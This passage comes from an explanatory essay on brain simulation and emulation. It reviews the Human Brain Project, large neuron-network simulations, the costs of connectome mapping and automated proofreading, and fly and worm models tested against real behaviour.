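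Many neuroscientists thought the plan premature, since nobody knew enough about neurons, synapses or wiring to fill in such a model. The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders removed a large part of its cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. About 150 researchers sent the Commission an open letter, and several hundred more soon signed it. They wrote that the project was too narrow and likely to miss its goals. They wanted an independent panel to review its science and management, and threatened to boycott the project's partner funding otherwise. If the review went badly, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly.

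The project's leaders replied that the critics had misunderstood it. They said it was mainly an effort to build computing tools for all of neuroscience, and that cognitive research could continue with separate funding. This was hard to reconcile with the talk of a simulated human brain that had made the project famous. In March 2015, a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich centre, largely sided with the critics and faulted the project for raising unrealistic expectations. Around the same time, the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram. From then on, the Human Brain Project concentrated on infrastructure.

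Blue Brain continued separately in Switzerland and published its best-known result in October 2015, a model of about 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Its roughly 31,000 neurons belong to 207 types that differ in shape and electrical behaviour. Markram's team had measured only a small sample of the real connections, so it placed digital copies of reconstructed neurons in the volume and found where their branches came close together. It then removed most of these possible contacts, leaving about 37 million synapses that matched known densities and numbers per connected pair of neurons.

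The simulated tissue reproduced the results of a range of experiments without further tuning, a better test than most of the larger simulations have undergone. It also switched sharply between synchronised and irregular activity, depending partly on calcium levels. But its wiring did not match that of any real rat, and it lacked the inputs that cortex normally receives from the rest of the brain. Blue Brain later extended the approach to 4.2 million neurons. When the project closed in December 2024, a non-profit called the Open Brain Institute took over its software and models.

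The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It delivered a detailed atlas of human brain regions and EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and software. It also paid for much of the development of the neuromorphic machines SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Its most practical medical product was a set of personalised models of epileptic brains, which French hospitals have been testing as a guide for surgery. These models simulate the average activity of whole regions, not individual neurons. The project never produced a cell-level simulation of a human brain.

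Opinions of the Human Brain Project differ with the standard applied. It failed completely when measured against Markram's promise in Oxford. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that it largely failed, while the sociologist Tara Mahfoud (2026), in *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project*, examines successes as well as failures. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, concludes from the large neuroscience projects of 2014 that governance and clarity of vision matter and "can be visible early on". The open letter fits this lesson well, since it came nine months after the Human Brain Project started.

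### One man's brain scans

A different group simulated a network the size of a human brain at about the time the project ended, so a lack of computing power does not explain the failure. Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022, final version 2024). Each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times.

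The wiring came from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the paper's corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. An MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the Fudan model used about 24,000. The team gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter, which works out at about 830,000 per voxel in the cortex and over 40 million in the cerebellum. The team estimated how strongly voxels connect using diffusion MRI, which tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. Diffusion MRI cannot show which way a fibre carries signals or which neuron connects to which. Within those limits, the program chose connections at random. Another person's scans would have given a somewhat different network, but no network built this way would contain the scanned person's memories.

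The model averages about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 to 4,000 in a human brain by AI Impacts' estimate. The actual average may be lower. The team set an average of 100 inputs for neurons in the cerebellum, which make up about 80% of the model, and 1,000 for all the others. That gives only about 24 trillion synapses, half the stated total, and it is unclear what accounts for the rest. The GPUs had less than 5 bytes of memory for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) says that the Fudan software does not store information about individual synapses.

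Lu and colleagues compared their model with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They ran the model, calculated the blood signal it would produce in each voxel, and adjusted synapse strengths to bring that signal closer to Feng's. They repeated the adjustment for each new scan. Weather forecasters use similar methods to keep their models close to the latest observations. After three or four scans the settings had converged, and the simulated and real signals of the resting brain had an average correlation of 0.93.

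That is a measure of fit, since the researchers kept adjusting the model to follow the same signals they compared it with. It also came from a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. Lu and colleagues report that they could scale this network up as far as they liked and still get very similar blood signals, so the test cannot distinguish a human-sized network from one with less than a thousandth as many synapses.

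In a second experiment, Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The team used his scans to calculate what current would reproduce the activity in his primary visual area, injected that current into the same area of the model in place of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The correlation between the model's signals and the real ones was 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had fitted the current to the scans, but it averaged 0.53 over the whole brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem.

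To predict Feng's ratings, the researchers trained a linear formula on his real brain activity and applied it to the simulated activity. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.575, explaining about a third of the variation. This is some evidence that the simulated signals spread realistically. But the information about the pictures had come from Feng's own visual cortex, and a formula outside the model turned the activity into ratings. Unlike Feng, the simulation could not describe the pictures, explain a preference or remember the experiment the next day. It could not have learned to do these things by running longer, because its synapses never change.

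In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024), an outside assessment from Sandia National Laboratories, Wang and Aimone were impressed by the engineering. They credit the Fudan team with the first simulation of this size to use measured biological constraints and attempt a cognitive task, but say its experiments only "paint the brain in broad strokes". They also point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. The simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, so simulating one month would take more than five years.

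### A mouse cortex with branches

The Fugaku simulation is the clearest alternative to this approach. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, in 86 connected regions, with branching neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model that tracks ion flow and membrane voltage in many compartments of each cell. The institute supplied measurements of real mouse cells and a map of the connections between regions. These data are far better than MRI data, although they come from many animals and do not specify individual synapses.

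The detail required a lot of computing power. The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, or about 60 neurons per node, while the Fudan run averaged about 25 million neurons per computer. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the Fugaku simulation took about 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity.

So far, this model has shown that such a simulation can run. In the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute calls it a technical milestone, and Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the work in Japan, calls it "only the first step". The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no body or task. The researchers hope to use it to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks, but they must first show that it responds as a mouse's cortex does.

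### Has JUPITER run its human-scale model?

Diesmann was waiting for an exascale machine in 2013, and Europe's first, JUPITER, now exists at Jülich. His team plans to use it to simulate a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, but does not appear to have done the full-scale run by December 2026.

The largest simulation that Golosio and colleagues ran had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, which is 1% of the neurons and 3% of the synapses planned for JUPITER. It used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. They reached the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections only by projection. In a news report, Tangermann writes that researchers had demonstrated a network of that size, though the same article describes them as still preparing.

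Leonardo's operators did not allow larger runs, so the researchers estimated what larger networks would require. They had four GPUs each build its share of a much larger network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. This is a sensible way to check that a network will fit, but it cannot show how fast the network would run or how it would behave, because no activity can pass through the parts that were never built. In June 2026 NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented four major projects on JUPITER, and the one about the brain was a cellular map.

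The Jülich group and its partners also have a more realistic model, which covers 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. It has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and on 32 older GPUs it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues tested the new software by checking that it gave the same spike statistics as the previous version. Similarly, Lu and colleagues embedded a small test network in their large one and confirmed that it fired at the same moments as it did on an ordinary processor. Such tests are necessary, but they only check whether the software runs the model correctly, and the model itself could still be wrong.

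A Chinese group has already passed JUPITER's target. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, wired by much the same MRI method as Fudan's. They drew synaptic strengths and delays from normal distributions and left out plasticity, because too little is known about it to set its parameters across a whole brain.

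Like Izhikevich's simulation, CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating synapses from a random-number generator whenever they are needed to process a spike. In a test on a small part of the brain model, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the original. Regenerating synapses lost no information in Izhikevich's simulation or in that of Feng and colleagues, because the connections were already random. An emulation could not use this method, because it would have to reproduce the connections of a particular brain.

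Feng and colleagues offer less biological evidence than Fudan did. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and an epileptic one. They describe the healthy pattern as steadier and the epileptic one as more clustered, but they compare neither with recordings from patients. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking networks and functional MRI.

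### Why the neuron count says so little

Counts of neurons and synapses leave out the wiring, which presumably holds most of what distinguishes one brain from another. If all the neurons in a person's brain were reconnected at random, the counts could stay the same, but the person would be gone. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a random network of 860 million neurons, 1% of the human total, which ran on just 30 computers for a tenth of a second of model time. The paper states that such networks are "not anatomical or functional fractions of a human brain".

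Neurons also vary greatly in how much they matter to intelligence. In Fudan's model, 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. Doctors have described a few people born with almost no cerebellum who learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty. A simulation could therefore include 80% of the brain's neurons but leave out most of what makes someone intelligent.

Neuron counts also don't reflect how hard a model is to build or run. Fudan's network has over 9,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku mouse cortex, but it ran on far fewer computers. Blue Brain's 2015 model has by far the fewest neurons in the table, but its builders tested it against the most experiments. LineShine's network in 2026 had slightly fewer neurons than Izhikevich's in 2005, although hardware, software and data had all improved greatly in between.

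A better measure would be how well a model predicts results that its builders did not use to construct it, such as a new recording or the effect of silencing a group of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for this, and they recommend testing models on behaviour and responses to controlled interventions as well as on ordinary activity. The single-neuron recordings needed to test a model of a human brain this way do not yet exist.

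### What researchers have learned from them

The large runs have nevertheless shown that a network with as many neurons as a human brain can run on an existing computer at roughly a hundredth of the brain's speed, which was an open engineering question in 2005. Relative to real time, Fudan's simulation ran at least 36,000 times faster than Izhikevich's. Much of the gain came from using 14,012 GPUs instead of 27 processors, and Fudan's model had only about a twentieth as many synapses, but better software also helped. For example, Lu and colleagues chose which neurons to put on each GPU in a way that cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

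Researchers also have a scientific reason to simulate networks at full size. When a computer has too little memory, modellers can give each neuron fewer inputs and strengthen the ones that remain. Diesmann's group showed in 2015 that this can preserve average firing rates but generally changes how strongly neurons' activity is correlated. Studying those correlations therefore requires close to the real number of synapses per neuron. Diesmann told New Scientist, as Tangermann reports, that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". This may well be true of their dynamics, but no large simulation has yet been shown to gain a new ability, such as learning a task, because of its size. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, quoted in the same article, accepts that brain-sized simulations are possible but says "we can't make simulations of the brain".

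Adding more synapses is now largely a matter of buying more hardware. Lu and colleagues estimate that ten times the synaptic density, an average of about 5,600 synapses per neuron, would require about nine times the hardware, or some 126,000 GPUs of the kind they used, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. The builders would still have to guess where nearly all the synapses go, because a voxel of a living person's MRI scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

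## Scanning a brain in enough detail to copy it

To replace those guesses with measurements, researchers need images that show every synapse. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that specialists generally want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. Researchers can use such images to build a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

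### From a brain to a wiring diagram

As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through its brain to preserve the cells' structure. They then remove the brain and cut it into pieces that fit their equipment. Slabs 1 millimetre thick work well, but larger brains are harder to slice cleanly.

Most connectomes so far have come from electron microscopes. Technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal to make cell membranes stand out. They then image it in very thin layers, because anything just above or below a fibre would blur it. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Some laboratories cut the tissue into sections a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and image them one by one. Others image the surface of a block, shave off the top layer and repeat.

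Electron microscopes show membranes and synapses in fine detail, including which cells connect, but not which receptors and ion channels the cells have. These help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Gap junctions, about 2 nanometres wide, are also hard to find. Software can infer some of the missing chemistry from the images. FlyWire, a project that mapped the brain of a female fruit fly, used such software to assign a main neurotransmitter to most of the brain's neurons.

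Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling the molecules apart while roughly keeping their arrangement. A recent version called LICONN enlarges tissue 16-fold, which lets a standard light microscope distinguish details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Its developers traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes. They also labelled proteins in the same tissue, including ones that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. But LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and gels can swell unevenly and distort larger samples.

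Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from one to the next. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, a millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 of them, and one mistake can attach everything beyond it to the wrong cell. Human proofreaders find and correct split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons together.

All of these methods require a dead brain. Electron microscopes need very thin layers, and expansion pulls the tissue apart. X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, but the dose needed to show synapses would injure living cells. Researchers therefore see each brain at only one moment and cannot watch the same synapses change over several days, which would help them work out the rules of plasticity. If they later find they should have labelled another protein, they will probably need another brain.

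### What researchers have mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. They traced its neurons by hand on printed images, combining sections from several worms, and the project took well over a decade. Jain and Lichtman note that by 2021 researchers had mapped eight more worms in two years.

The table gives the most complete maps to date, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures.

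| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | 300 | All, in about ten worms |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | Brain | 139,255 | All |
| Male fruit fly, 2025 | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 | All |
| Larval zebrafish | Brain | Over 70,000 | In progress |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700, under 2% |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 104, or 0.65% |

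The newest complete connectome is of a male fly. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of a male fly's entire nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) credits the work to an international team and says researchers can now compare male and female fly brains synapse by synapse.

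In the zebrafish project, a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and reports that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. No finished map appears to have come out by December.

The mouse sample is 0.2% of a mouse brain, and Jain and Lichtman put the human sample at about a millionth of a human brain. Most neurons in the two samples have been traced only by software, and nobody has corrected the errors. The next large mouse projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. One of them, a $33 million project led by Harvard, seems to have lost US government support in 2025 when funding priorities changed, though the technical work continues.

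### What a mouse connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in inflation-adjusted dollars, compared with about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The zebrafish price does not apply to mammals, whose neurons are much larger and have more branches. Schons writes that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

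In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. According to Schons, it put the cost of imaging at $200 million to $300 million and of proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, cite Wellcome's work for a proofreading cost of only "upwards of $1 billion". But they also cite it as showing that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, which fits the $7 billion to $21 billion range much better.

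In a 2026 essay, Schons argues that a full map of a mouse brain is now possible in about five years for $100 million, more than 98% below Wellcome's lowest total. Schons attributes the reduction to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and a program called PATHFINDER.

*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues) describes a system that proposes many ways to join fragments of neurons and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. On the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software. The team calculated from this that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than previous estimates assumed. This projection is based on a small sample of high-quality images, and nobody has yet tested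 it on a whole brain.

Even if the projection is right, $100 million looks too low. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, which seems to mean per hour of human work. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. Zanichelli and colleagues put outsourced proofreaders' pay at about $10 an hour, so this would cost $74 million. Dividing Wellcome's range by 84 gives a similar or higher figure, $83 million to $250 million. Proofreading alone would therefore use most or all of the $100 million, before any imaging. Later in the essay, Schons gives a more believable estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse and tens of millions for each one after.

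Protein barcodes could reduce the work further by making neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into a mouse's brain. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins. Researchers then expand the tissue and stain for one set of proteins after another. If there is a gap in a neuron's traced path, software can look for the same combination on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away. In about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus (a region important for memory), this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than staining with a single colour.

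Eighteen proteins allow at most 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations of present and absent. A mouse has far more neurons than that, so many cells would share a barcode, although their positions would usually distinguish them. Reaching the cells is a harder problem, because the best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of them. A person would also have to receive the viruses while alive, because dead cells cannot make the proteins. The gains from barcodes and PATHFINDER do not simply multiply, since the barcodes require light microscopy and Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images.

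### Can software do the proofreading?

The best test of Schons's claim would be a complete map of a mouse brain, which no one has made yet. But studies in 2025 and 2026 tested the claim's most important assumption, that software can take over proofreading.

*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested several general-purpose AI models on proofreading tasks from the fly and mouse maps, and even the best did worse than experts. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A specialised model trained on these decisions reached human-level accuracy.

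*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to test models that answer questions about images. Random guessing would score 50%. With no examples to learn from, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 57% and 73%. The best of three smaller, specially trained models scored 95% at recognising split errors and about 91% at merge errors. In another test, models trained only on mouse and fly tissue scored at most 83% and 77% on human tissue.

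Software with scores like these would save a great deal of labour, but it is not accurate enough to work alone. Li and colleagues note that FlyWire's proofreaders made about three million corrections. If software got 5% of that many decisions wrong, it would leave 150,000 mistakes in a brain the size of a poppy seed. The test was also easier than real proofreading because the models judged places that experts had already corrected, along with similar places for comparison, and did not have to search a whole brain for errors. However, the confidence estimates from the model in *ConnectomeBench2* were fairly reliable, so people might need to check only the doubtful cases.

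*Autoproof* (2025) describes software that automatically attached fragments to neurons in the latest fly map, of a male, and saved about four person-years of work. Software has improved since most of the work on the map took place. Proofreading will probably become less expensive than Wellcome assumed, but no completed map has yet shown savings near 84-fold.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. An image of it with voxels 10 nanometres wide would contain 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes each, they would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons. It would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (0.019 zettabytes), which several of the largest data centres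 could hold between them.

Imaging would be harder to speed up. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, average at most about 200 million voxels a second. Twenty of them would take four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain would take one machine about 190,000 years, or 38,000 machines five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and that maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same again. At those prices, imaging one human brain in five years would cost between $38 billion and $760 billion.

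Light microscopes might scan a human brain for much less. One recent design, ExA-SPIM, captures about 950 million voxels a second and costs $175,000 to $250,000 to build. If it could produce LICONN's voxels at that speed, about 16,000 of these microscopes could image a human brain in a year. They would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and data processing. ExA-SPIM currently can't resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres, so engineers would have to maintain its speed while expanding the tissue much more. Staining for more proteins than the microscope can distinguish at once would mean scanning the whole brain again for each new set.

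Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by a thousand, assuming that proofreading will by then be almost entirely automatic. Schons also gives an optimistic budget of tens of billions for the first complete human emulation. That is less than the estimated cost of the first map alone, so Schons must be assuming that prices will fall further before the work begins.

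Estimates of a few billion dollars assume fast light microscopes, few rounds of staining and practically free proofreading. Proofreading with current software is far from free. At the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, a human brain would need 18 billion hours of proofreading, which would cost $180 billion at $10 an hour. Proofreading would have to become about a hundred times more efficient still to cost less than $2 billion. Using voxels 25 nanometres wide would cut the data about 16-fold, but they are coarser than specialists recommend, and the thinnest axons would be only two voxels across.

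### Why recording a living brain is harder

Even a perfect connectome would leave many of an emulation's settings uncertain, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. Researchers could estimate these much better if they could record every neuron in a living brain, but by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, nobody has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell them apart. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, for a few minutes at a time, and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain. In people, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

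The recordings that capture the most neurons use light. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when they fire and calcium enters them. This works well in larval zebrafish because they are small and nearly transparent. In a mouse, tissue scatters the light, and even the best microscopes can show individual cells no deeper than 1 to 1.3 millimetres below the surface. The human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. Making people's neurons glow would also require genetic changes that Zanichelli and colleagues consider unworkable for now, partly on ethical grounds.

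The more cells a microscope scans, the less time it has for each, so the signal becomes noisier or the recording slower. Brighter light would help, but it damages cells. The calcium signal rises and fades more slowly than a spike, so closely spaced spikes blur together. Other proteins respond directly to voltage and can show single spikes, but they are dim and usually allow only a few minutes of recording. Electrodes can time spikes precisely, but each one has to push through tissue, and a probe typically records hundreds of neurons. Inserting enough of them to record all 86 billion neurons would destroy the brain.

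According to Schons, optical microscopes can sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The human figure is about 860,000 times the current rate. The calculation leaves out chemical signals, and sensors exist for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and similar substances in the brain.

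Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than recording its activity because fixed tissue does not change. A laboratory with half the microscopes it wanted can take twice as long, or share the slices with other laboratories. Researchers have to record activity in a living brain as it happens, and a spike lasts about a millisecond. Recording may not be enough either, because many different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce the same activity. To tell these combinations apart, researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and see how others respond, which is currently impossible across a whole mammalian brain.

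A 2026 review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* similarly concludes that the accuracy of a copy of a particular person's brain depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, and that a complete map of human synapses is currently far beyond technical and economic reach. In the same piece, Jianfeng Feng, whose brain scans supplied the wiring for Fudan's simulation, says that current models reproduce only "selected structural and functional features".

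The main alternative is to use neurons' shape, connections and proteins to predict how they behave. Researchers would learn to make these predictions from tissue in which they had measured both activity and structure, as in the zebrafish project and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and then apply the method to brains they could only scan. Schons calls this approach speculative and says few people have explored it. Predictions about human neurons would be especially hard to check. Researchers can keep slices of surgically removed tissue alive and measure how individual cells respond to electric current, but a slice cannot show how those cells would behave in an intact brain.

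Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality, because the necessary data would come from many individuals. Generic emulations would still be enough for the threshold claim, but settings learned from some brains would have to work with wiring scanned from another.

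## Whether a wiring diagram yields behaviour: worms, flies and fish

Researchers have complete connectomes for several small animals, so they can already test models of these animals that combine wiring with borrowed settings. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the wiring leaves many of a model's settings open, including how long a signal takes to cross each synapse. Modellers have to measure these settings, borrow them from other neurons, or search for values that make the model behave like the animal.

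### Different settings, same rhythm

Searching for values that work has a well-known weakness, because very different values can produce almost identical behaviour. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small circuit that makes muscles in a crustacean's stomach contract in rhythm. They reduced it to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, then simulated all 20.25 million combinations of 150 trios of neurons and 135,000 sets of synapse strengths. About 2% produced rhythms like those of real animals, and some of these behaved almost identically even though their neurons and synapses had very different settings.

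*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of more recent models of the same circuit. Their rhythms all had the same order and similar timing, yet for seven of the 15 parameters, the values across the collection covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

Degeneracy helps emulation in one way, because a copy may work without exactly the right value for every synapse. But it also means a model can match every recording of a circuit and still have the wrong settings, and the error may show up only when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing a circuit, for example by injecting current, can expose differences between circuits that had seemed identical. An emulation fitted to recordings of a resting brain might similarly go wrong when frightened or given a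 simulated drug.

Averaging over many animals does not solve the problem. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues averaged the settings of model neurons that all fired in the same pattern, and the resulting neuron fired in a different one. The generic human emulations that Schons expects, which would combine data from many individuals, could have this problem in every circuit.

The crab circuit tolerates large changes in some parameters but is highly sensitive to others, according to *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*. Another study gives its main finding in its title, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. Intrinsic conductances depend on a neuron's own ion channels, which electron microscopes do not show. If the same is true of other circuits, the standard method of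 mapping brains captures synaptic data but misses the properties to which circuit function is more sensitive.

### The worm after forty years

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, has built a simulated worm body that moves through fluid, along with software for modelling the nervous system. In its early demonstrations, programmers supplied the wave of muscle contractions that made the body crawl. In 2014 one of the project's founders connected a much simplified version of the wiring diagram to a two-wheeled Lego robot, which stopped or changed direction near obstacles. The robot attracted a lot of attention, but it is hard to say how worm-like its behaviour was, since many simple circuits would also make it avoid a wall.

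BAAIWorm, which a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, is considerably more realistic. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into many compartments, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The group adjusted the strengths of the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons was about as correlated as it is in recordings of living worms. The virtual worm then moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, its synapses never change, and it uses another set of fitted numbers to convert the motor neurons' activity into muscle contractions. It reproduces one kind of behaviour and does not copy any individual worm.

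The worm is hard to simulate partly because its connectome shows little about function, not even which connections excite and which inhibit. Many of its neurons also respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of all-or-nothing spikes, so the usual simple models fit them badly.

Recording the missing information is hard even in such a small animal. Recordings that cover half of the worm's neurons require holding it still, and Schons reports that the share drops below a third when it can move. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second. Its body bends into waves, circles and loops that tracking software cannot follow, so researchers lose track of which glowing dot in the recording is which neuron.

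Critics of brain emulation often point out that four decades with the worm's wiring diagram have not produced a working simulation of the worm. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record, in some ways harder than animals with far more neurons. This reasonably explains the delay, but it isn't reassuring about humans, whose neurons will be much harder to record. The worm also provides direct evidence that wiring is insufficient. When researchers stimulated individual neurons and watched the activity spread, the anatomical connections did not predict its path well. Some signals travelled outside the synapses, as chemicals that diffuse between cells.

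Such stimulation experiments could eventually supply what the worm's connectome lacks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to switch genetically altered neurons on and off with light, to work out systematically how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. The worm has about 91,000 ordered pairs of neurons, so testing the effect of each neuron on every other would be a large but manageable task. A mouse has about 5 × 10^15 pairs, so researchers would have to infer general rules from a small sample.

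### Predicting a fly's reflexes

Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties. When a neuron spikes, it affects each of its targets in proportion to the number of synapses between them. FlyWire's neurotransmitter assignments determine whether it excites or inhibits them. The team took nearly all the other values from earlier studies and adjusted only the strength per synapse. At the value they chose, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

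The team made some of the model's sensory neurons fire and checked which other neurons responded. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths, so the result depends on the fly's particular connections and not just on the network's size.

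They then compared the model with living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four also extended it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because 92 of the types had none. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that extend the proboscis, with only one false positive.

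Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct. Excluding the proboscis test, 84% were correct, or about 49 out of 58. Some of these predictions revealed something new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating these neurons would suppress feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and that another group would not, although both groups connect to it directly.

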